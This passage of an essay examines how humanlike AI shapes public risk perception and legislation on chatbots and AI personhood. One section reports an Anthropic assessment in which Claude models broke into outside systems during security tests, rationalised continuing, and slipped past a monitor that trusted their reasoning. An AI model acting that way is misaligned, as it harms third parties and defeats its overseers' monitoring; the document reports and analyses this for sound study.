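The value of *b* could also be negative, as in the first row, if a friendly face makes people trust a machine. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) considers chatbots that people might use for decisions such as financial investments. It predicts that perceived humanlikeness will affect perceived risk but leaves the direction open, and suggests that trust may explain some of the effect. It also cites earlier research showing that humanlikeness can make AI seem riskier, depending on the design.

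Researchers could measure *b* by showing people two systems that pose the same hazard but differ in how humanlike they are. The 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues used nearly this design. People who saw the android reported more realistic threat than people who saw the humanoid, but only if they had heard that robots outperform humans.

No single value of *b* fits this pattern. A more realistic formula would include a term that multiplies hazard by humanlikeness, so that a human appearance adds more worry when a machine already seems powerful. If so, people may barely react to a humanlike greeter that can only give directions. They would be most likely to misjudge risk when comparing two capable machines, only one of which looks human.

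### Danger without humanlikeness

Some real systems resemble the software agent in the example. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

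The danger did not depend on a humanlike face or apparent feelings. Each test involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and anyone watching would have seen only text and commands. But the models were highly autonomous, which people already find threatening, so the public would not necessarily overlook such a system.

Claude also holds friendly conversations as a chatbot, so the same model can seem humanlike in one setting and impersonal in another. How dangerous it is can also depend on the setting. The models in these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. The way a model chats is therefore poor evidence of what it might do elsewhere.

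In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

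One type of automated monitor would also have missed that incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In both cases, accepting a machine's account of itself made the danger look smaller. Anthropic blamed its own error partly on the rush to disclose the incidents, but the error still shows how a humanlike trait, in this case fluent explanation, can lower perceived risk.

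News of such incidents can also make people overestimate the danger. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Four break-ins are easier to remember than the fact that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. But most people will never see any of these transcripts, and an automated search can miss things, so even someone who knows both numbers will find it hard to judge how concerned to be.

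### Fear, dismissal and the direction of the error

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The public's error is what we would expect if dismissal of AI dominated public opinion, whereas fear of humanlike machines might lead people to overestimate it.

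Some forecasts were far too low. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had reached 53% a year before that date.

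We would expect this if people play down machines to protect human uniqueness, but Todd's comparison does not identify the cause. His explanations for his own errors do not depend on feelings about human uniqueness. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

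AI researchers made similar errors. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. People who build AI seem unlikely to dismiss it out of wounded pride, although Turing expected intellectuals to be especially reluctant to accept thinking machines.

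The AI effect would not by itself lead to low forecasts, because it doesn't involve denying what machines can do. If people underestimate AI to protect human uniqueness, they should underestimate it most on abilities they consider distinctively human, such as humour or empathy. People who believe strongly in human uniqueness should also underestimate it more than others do. Forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue are a poor test of either prediction.

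People can also underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its danger. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Someone could have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still have judged the immediate threat to jobs fairly accurately.

People may fear some machines too much and dismiss the risks of others. The same person could be too worried about an android in a video and not worried enough about software that manages a power grid. Averaging that person's judgments across all AI systems would hide both errors.

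Critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

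The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed judgments of immediate harms. "Not significant" means the result could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made.

| Judgment of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
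|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, which did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Concern about one danger of AI therefore doesn't seem to reduce concern about others. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, which may not reflect what holds their attention over months of news coverage. The headlines were also about catastrophe, so the experiments didn't test whether a threat to human uniqueness distracts people from practical risks.

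Participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about the same if they occurred, even though human extinction would affect more people than a biased hiring program. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to express the difference, or people may give high ratings to anything that sounds bad. Either way, ratings like these are a poor guide to how people would weigh a very large danger against a smaller one.

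### Whether the reaction is an error at all

A belief caused by a sense of threat may still be true. A man who distrusts all AI because an android once unsettled him would have been right to distrust the models in Anthropic's security tests. But his judgment is still unreliable, because he would also have distrusted a harmless program.

Two errors can also cancel out on average. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5 in the earlier example, so that people underestimate real hazards and also react to humanlikeness. The humanoid's perceived risk is then 5.5 and the agent's is 4.5. Their average is 5, which equals the average of the true hazards, 2 and 8. A poll about AI in general would suggest that people were worried by the right amount, even though they were more worried about the humanoid, the less hazardous machine.

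A deeper objection is that people may be reacting to a real loss. Someone might not want a robot to conduct funerals, even if they judge its risks correctly, because they think a person should comfort the bereaved. If a loss of human standing is itself a harm, a machine's humanlikeness is evidence of that harm, and the reaction is not a distortion.

Researchers who study risk have argued about a similar problem for decades. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders." He thought many public fears were blunders caused by mental shortcuts, such as the availability heuristic, and that people would correct them by thinking more carefully. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that judgments of risk, including those of experts, are pervaded by cultural worldviews, or ideas about how society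 should work, such as a preference for equality or hierarchy. They argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing such judgments as failures of reasoning.

Both positions could be partly right about the same person. In the earlier example, suppose that *a* is 1 and a woman reacts to humanlikeness with a *b* of 1, so the humanoid seems more dangerous to her than the agent. On reflection, she decides the loss of human standing deserves a weight of only 0.6. The humanoid would then score 7.4 and the agent 8.6, so she would worry more about the agent. Most of her reaction expresses a value, but the remaining 0.4 is distortion, and it was enough to reverse her ranking.

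Research on worldviews also supports Sunstein's side by showing that values can interfere with factual judgments. In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan and other researchers gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to find the right answer, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited their political views. A wish to preserve humanity's special status may be reasonable, but it could similarly lead someone to treat weak evidence of danger as strong.

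This disagreement suggests a way to study the reaction to humanlike machines. If the reaction is a mistake caused by quick intuition, people who think more carefully should react less. If people are defending an identity, careful thinkers who believe strongly in human uniqueness might react the most, because they are better at finding arguments for what they already believe. In the United States, people who understand science better tend to agree more with scientists on topics that don't divide the public along cultural lines, such as genetically modified food. Left and right do not yet disagree sharply about AI, but belief in human uniqueness could divide people in a different way. None of the experiments on humanlike machines described so far tested these predictions.

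Researchers could also give people strong evidence that a particular machine is safe and won't take anyone's job, then ask whether they still want it restricted. Those who change their minds were probably worried about practical harm. Those who still want restrictions may be expressing a value, although some may not believe the evidence.

Leaving such questions to experts would exclude some people's values, even if experts might seem better placed to decide them. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) concede that the best defence of Sunstein's approach may be that expert analysis protects the law from a divisive contest between worldviews. They still want procedures that would make regulation rational while respecting those different worldviews.

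Calling a reaction a value does not settle whether a government should act on it. The questionnaires on identity threat came from research on prejudice, including how people respond to immigrants. A majority group's wish to keep its status is also a value, and acting on it can harm other people. Machines may have no interests to harm, but if an AI system could suffer, a policy that protected humanity's status might harm it. Lawmakers would also have to weigh the interests of people who want humanlike machines, such as a lonely man who might prefer a companion robot with a face, against the discomfort of people who will never meet the robot.

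## How these reactions could bias democratic decisions about AI

Reactions to humanlike machines could affect which AI issues legislators take up, which systems they regulate, what rules they choose and how strictly officials enforce them. Any of these decisions would be biased if it treated two systems differently because one seems more human, when seeming human doesn't affect how much harm a system could do. People who count a loss of human standing as a harm would consider fewer of these decisions biased.

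No study has traced one of these reactions from voters to a law. The evidence is mostly the wording of laws and the reasons lawmakers give for them, which may not be their real reasons.

### Which issues get attention

If humanlike AI attracted too much attention, legislatures would spend more time on chatbots than on equally harmful systems that don't seem human. Chatbots have received a lot of attention in the United States, where the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One of its categories covers rules on "humanized/emotional systems", but others cover matters such as age checks, audits and advertising.

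The number of bills isn't enough to judge whether this attention is excessive. We would also need to know how many bills concern other kinds of AI and how much harm each kind does. Chatbots are also the form of AI that many people use most directly, so we would expect many bills about them even if nobody felt threatened.

In 2026, California's legislature passed AI bills that went well beyond chatbots, covering employers, advertisers, online platforms and healthcare providers, among others (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). One bill would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Such a system could be a scoring program with no face or voice, but the rule might still appeal to people who feel that a machine should not judge a person.

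Individual tragedies also draw attention. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, a California law on children's use of companion chatbots. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) includes a photograph from that day of Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had reportedly "coached" him. A death like this can make a danger seem more common than it is, but a death caused by a dangerous toy would have the same effect. It also gives legislators a reason to act that is unrelated to human uniqueness.

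The other laws Newsom signed that day support this explanation. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package was intended to protect children online. California restricted social media feeds as well as chatbots, even though feeds don't resemble people.

### Which systems the rules cover

Some laws apply to AI because it is powerful, and others because it behaves like a person. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, is of the second kind. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it covers AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and have a procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm.

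Adam's Law keeps this definition but replaces the rules for children. Most of the new duties start in July 2027. Companies will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that allow children will have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and turn off its long-term memory of conversations by default.

China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), they cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Companies must remind users to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use, and must intervene when they detect signs of dependence or extreme distress.

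Illinois chose a different approach in a law its governor signed in July 2026. The law sets reporting standards for large-scale dangers, such as AI helping someone make a chemical weapon or commit a cyberattack (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California and New York passed similar laws in late 2025.

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with a machine. *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) reports that this article began to apply in August 2026. Since then, the act has also let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and restrict their access to the market.

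| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a system under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Humanlike responses and the ability to sustain a relationship |
| China's rules on humanlike services | In force | Simulating a person in sustained emotional interaction |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Interacting with people or generating artificial content, among other uses |
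| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Broad capability, with stricter duties for the most powerful models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed into law | More than $500 million in annual revenue and very large computing power |

California and China both exempt customer service chatbots, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about emotional dependence more than about defending the line between humans and machines. A customer service chatbot that sounds exactly like a person blurs that line more than a clumsy companion chatbot does. Lobbying by businesses may also help explain the exemptions.

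Some of the language around China's rules is closer to the psychology of human uniqueness. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by a Hong Kong news agency, explains the reminders that a user is talking to AI partly as a response to a blurred boundary between people and machines. Ferrari and colleagues asked about almost the same blurring with androids. The report also states that, under the rules, the role of humanlike services is to assist and serve humans, which sounds like a statement about rank. But it presents the blurred boundary as a problem for people who use these services for a long time, and confusion can harm them whether or not anyone thinks humanity is special.

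Some good reasons for these laws don't depend on identity threat. One is deception, since someone who thinks they are talking to a person may reveal a secret or send money. Another is that people may become dependent on AI. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. A Fudan University psychologist told Xinhua that children and older people are especially prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant.

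Humanlikeness is therefore relevant to some harms and not others. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 AI systems, of which 20 are companions. Ten systems make users dependent, and nine of those are companions. Ten could help with a serious cyberattack, and two of those are companions. A law that covers only companions would reach 90% of the systems that make users dependent, but 20% of those that could help with a cyberattack. The same definition can therefore be sensible in a law on dependence and a mistake in a law on cyberattacks.

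For example, a companion law would not have applied when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, because nobody was forming a relationship with the models. Illinois's law has the opposite gap, because a small company's companion app could harm a lonely teenager even if the company's revenue were far below the law's $500 million threshold.

Lawmakers biased by these reactions might regulate AI companions and neglect powerful models. California, the EU and New York have regulated both. New York added restrictions on chatbots' behaviour with children in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These places have not neglected powerful models, although the existence of these laws doesn't show whether they divided their effort sensibly.

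### Laws that deny AI personhood

Concern about human uniqueness is easier to see in laws on legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, so a legal person does not need to be conscious or human. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US states that have introduced or passed laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

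In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, Tennessee's bill has been law since April, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. Such large majorities don't necessarily mean that legislators feel strongly. Few voters or companies are asking for AI personhood, so politicians risk very little by voting against it.

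Some sponsors have given reasons that clearly concern what makes humans special:

- **Ohio:** asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his image. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, also quote him as saying that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human".
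- **Oklahoma:** according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Representative Cody Maynard argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He mentioned people who were trying to marry AI companions.
- **Tennessee:** Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) refers to AI's expansion into "areas previously reserved for human beings", including the job of chief executive.

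These statements show a belief in human uniqueness, but not necessarily a sense that it is under threat.

The sponsors also had practical reasons. The Regulatory Review reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a Democratic legislator's plan to prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. If a company could blame a legally separate machine for an injury, the victim might have nobody to sue who could pay damages.

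Other political disputes explain some of the bills. In Washington state, a legislator proposed denying legal status to many nonhuman things after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. His bill treated AI the same way as weather and atmospheric gases. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of 11 categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Their legislators may have been applying a broader view of who counts as a person rather than reacting to machines in particular.

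People can also oppose AI personhood for reasons that don't depend on human pride. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that giving them personhood would be disastrous, partly because humans could lose control of AI. A person could accept this argument and still think that a machine might one day deserve moral consideration.

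The wording of a bill can help separate these motives. To stop a company from blaming its software, a state only needs to make people or companies responsible for what the software does. Tennessee's law goes slightly further by excluding AI from the legal meaning of "person". Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further still and would "declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient".

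That declaration adds little to liability, since a company can be responsible for harm caused by something sentient, such as a guard dog. It looks like the denial that psychologists have observed in people who feel threatened. When a bill goes beyond its practical purpose, concern about human uniqueness is a more plausible explanation, though a sponsor might just want to settle the question in advance.

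### Which rule lawmakers choose and how strictly they enforce it

Bias could also lead lawmakers to choose harsher rules for humanlike AI than for equally harmful systems. Telling users that a chatbot is a machine is a mild requirement. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes a much harsher proposal, as first introduced. By contrast, Illinois responded to the danger of AI helping to make chemical weapons by requiring companies to report on that danger.

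The two choices come from different states, and a bill as introduced may reflect the views of only one or two people, so the difference is less suspicious than it would be if one legislature had made both choices. According to FastDemocracy, the governor signed a version in May 2026 that calls for a report to him and legislative leaders by the end of January 2027.

A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as consumer products and could make their providers liable for an injury even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill has been in committee since October 2026. It follows a model law, written by consumer and privacy groups, that treats chatbots as products rather than people.

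Someone who insists that a chatbot is only a product might want very strict rules for it, because companies are responsible for the products they sell. Support for regulation may therefore come from people who dismiss AI as well as from people who fear it.

In Europe, the maximum fines for humanlike AI are not especially severe. A company that breaks the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* (John, 2026). The same maximum applies to companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

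The timing is less even. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the chatbot rules took effect while penalties for high-risk AI remained on hold. High-risk AI includes many systems used in hiring and lending, which can do serious harm without seeming human. Adding a notice to a chatbot is much easier than testing a hiring system for bias, and companies had lobbied for more time on the harder rules. This explains the order more simply than the idea that humanlikeness pushed chatbots up the agenda, although the order is consistent with both.

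Rules can have strong effects before anyone enforces them. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their chatbots before China's rules took effect. The rules regulate such services without banning them, so some users may have lost a companion that the companies could have kept offering with safeguards.

Most of these laws are too new to compare how they are enforced. Once there are enough cases, researchers could compare how often regulators investigate companion apps and faceless systems after complaints about similarly serious harm. A higher rate for companion apps would be evidence of bias if the complaints were equally easy to investigate.

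### Effects on politics beyond AI

Feeling threatened by machines might also change how people treat each other and what kind of society they want. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by the psychologist Feng Yu and colleagues, all with Chinese participants. The researchers proposed that robots make people feel less in control, and that people then prefer a clear hierarchy because it makes the world more predictable.

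In the first experiment, 270 people read an article that described robots either as replacing human workers or as a fad. Those who read about replacement felt less in control and preferred hierarchy more strongly. In the second, 400 people read similar articles, and half then wrote about a time when they had been in control. In that half, the article about replacement did not increase the preference for hierarchy. This is better evidence that control matters than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed people's sense of control directly.

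In the third experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots either performing tasks well or struggling. They then read an essay describing society either as orderly, with strong laws for dealing with AI, or as disordered and unprepared. Seeing capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read about a disordered society.

Yu concluded that governments should establish a reliable system for governing robots. The result suggests that believing in good regulation can calm people, but the essays were fabricated, so the reassurance did not depend on any real protection. A law that only sounds strict, such as one declaring that AI is not a person, might reassure voters just as well without making any system safer.

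These results are also far removed from national politics. In the third experiment, participants rated their preference for hierarchy at work, and someone who wants a clear chain of command in an office may not want an authoritarian government. The experiments can't isolate identity threat either, because robots that replace workers also threaten people's jobs.

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies on whether robots make people less willing to help others. Two used data from Eurobarometer, a regular survey of public opinion in the EU, with samples of 27,901 people in 2017 and 26,751 in 2012. The 2017 sample provides much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

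The 2017 data included how threatened each person felt by robots but not how generous each person was, so Xu and colleagues used a national giving score. Everyone in France scored 33, and everyone in Sweden scored 41. The analysis therefore compares generosity across 28 countries, not across thousands of individuals. Richer countries had much higher giving scores (a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of GDP), and people in them felt slightly less threatened by robots. The analysis controlled for GDP, but countries differ in many other ways.

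The 2012 data are better because they include each person's support for humanitarian aid. People who felt more threatened by robots supported aid less, but the correlation was only −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. People interested in science tended to feel less threatened and to support aid more. Holding interest in science constant gives a partial correlation of about −0.10, calculated from the published figures.

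The experiments provide more direct evidence. In one with 161 people, those led to feel more threatened by robots offered less encouragement in letters to people who needed help. In another, with 400 people, a greater threat from robots made participants less willing to help members of other groups, but not members of their own.

That last result seems to conflict with research by Jackson and colleagues, in which thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced against other human groups. Xu and colleagues adapted their materials from Jackson's, but the two teams measured different outcomes. A person might be more willing to have an immigrant as a neighbour and still be less willing to give up time or money to help one.

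Jackson and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the conflicting evidence. They acknowledge that prejudice is high in countries where automation is advancing fastest. In their account, people may blame human competitors when automation is an abstract force that slowly reduces jobs, but may see all humans as on the same side when they picture a robot taking a worker's place. Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* supports the first part of this argument by linking automation with hostility towards immigrants, whom many people see as competitors for work. But the argument doesn't explain the experiment on helping other groups, which used materials much like Jackson's.

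Familiarity with AI might increase people's solidarity with other humans even if they don't feel threatened by AI. In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) found that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humanity as a whole, even after accounting for how threatened they felt by AI. The link appeared in samples of 806, 886 and 981 people, and in a smaller comparison of Easterners and Westerners.

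However, each person's score in the first study was their identification with humanity minus their identification with China, so a weak attachment to China would raise the score even if someone felt no closer to humanity. People with a more international outlook may also be more likely to try new technology. The analysis of 981 people accounted for international mobility, but that is only one part of such an outlook.

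Together, these studies do not support a clear prediction about whether humanlike AI will make politics more hostile. The effect seems to depend on what people imagine the machines doing, whom they compare themselves with, and whether they think anyone is in control.

### Whether officials share the public's reactions

Even if the public reacts strongly to humanlike machines, the officials who make decisions might not. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and cities. They collected 524 responses in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

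The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The timing is consistent with officials reacting to a machine that could converse like a person, but ChatGPT also made AI's practical effects much easier to imagine, and news coverage grew a lot.

Officials' expectations were mostly about practical harm. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected weaker data security. Majorities supported these six policies, which also mostly address practical problems:

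| Policy | Officials who thought it would be beneficial |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% |
| Rules to ensure AI is safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust rules, which limit companies' market power | 58% |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% |
| Checking AI used in hiring for bias | 52% |

Judging people is the task on this list that many would most want to reserve for humans, but the policy on judicial decisions was less popular than the one on data privacy. This is evidence against a strong identity reaction, but it is weak because officials may have known less about AI in courts. The reported results include no measure of concern about human uniqueness, so we can't tell from the survey whether officials are as concerned about it as the public is.

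Just over half of the officials felt they weren't informed enough to make decisions about AI. People who know little about a system may rely more on how it looks or sounds, as participants in the Corion experiments seemed to do when they assumed that a sentient AI was autonomous. But officials can ask experts for advice, which most participants in psychology experiments can't do.

The survey is also weak evidence about the officials who write the most important AI laws. It excluded state and federal officials, and 57% of participants thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About 72% of those who gave their gender were men, and in other research women have reported more anxiety about AI. Politicians can respond to voters' fears without sharing them, so measuring officials' feelings would reveal only part of any bias.

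### Ways to reduce the bias

Better polls would help politicians find out what their voters want. Pollsters typically ask whether AI should be regulated, and the answers group people who fear accidents with people who dislike machines that imitate humans. Pollsters could instead ask separately about a safety test, a duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and a rule reserving certain jobs for people. They should also randomize the order of the questions to measure whether asking about human uniqueness first affects the answers about safety.

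A second method is to describe the same system in different ways. Suppose a poll asks whether a company should need a licence for AI that allocates hospital beds. Half the respondents read about "Clara", who "decides" which patients get a bed, and the other half read about software that assigns beds. Within each half, some respondents read that the system has a good safety record and the rest read that it has made serious errors. If the name and wording raised support for a licence by 10 percentage points and the errors raised it by 3, the humanlike description would have affected opinion more than the evidence of danger did.

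If about 60% of people support a licence, a poll of around 750 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two descriptions. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 3,000 people. The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that changing the wording might have little effect, in which case politicians could worry less about this kind of bias. But the method works only when humanlikeness is irrelevant to the harm. It wouldn't work for a companion chatbot, because removing the emotional language from the description would also remove the main reason to worry about it.

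Legislators could apply a similar test to their own bills by asking whether they would want the same rule for a system that did equal harm without seeming human. If a bill limits chatbots because they keep children online for hours, its sponsors should be able to explain why it does or doesn't cover video feeds that do the same. Legislators could still pass a law to protect human dignity, but they would have to defend it on that basis.

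Deliberation is a more ambitious remedy. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen largely by lottery hear from experts, discuss an issue for several days and make recommendations. Participants could learn what a machine can do and who controls it, which should correct guesses based on its appearance. They could also discuss whether some roles should belong to humans even if a machine would perform them safely.

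There is no direct evidence that deliberation reduces bias against humanlike machines. Research by Kahan and colleagues suggests it might not, since people who are good at reasoning can use that skill to defend what they already believe. An assembly could test whether deliberation helps by asking participants, before and after the discussion, to rank a friendly humanoid and a faceless but more dangerous program by risk. Assemblies are also small, so their members may reach a careful judgment that most voters have never considered and do not share.

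Finally, lawmakers can make mistakes easier to correct. The Regulatory Review criticises the laws on AI personhood because none of them expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its law expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Lawmakers could also require a review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the scientific understanding of AI has materially changed. Britain's standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience could serve as a model. A review would make legislators reconsider the law when they knew more about the machines, though it would not remove their feelings about human uniqueness.
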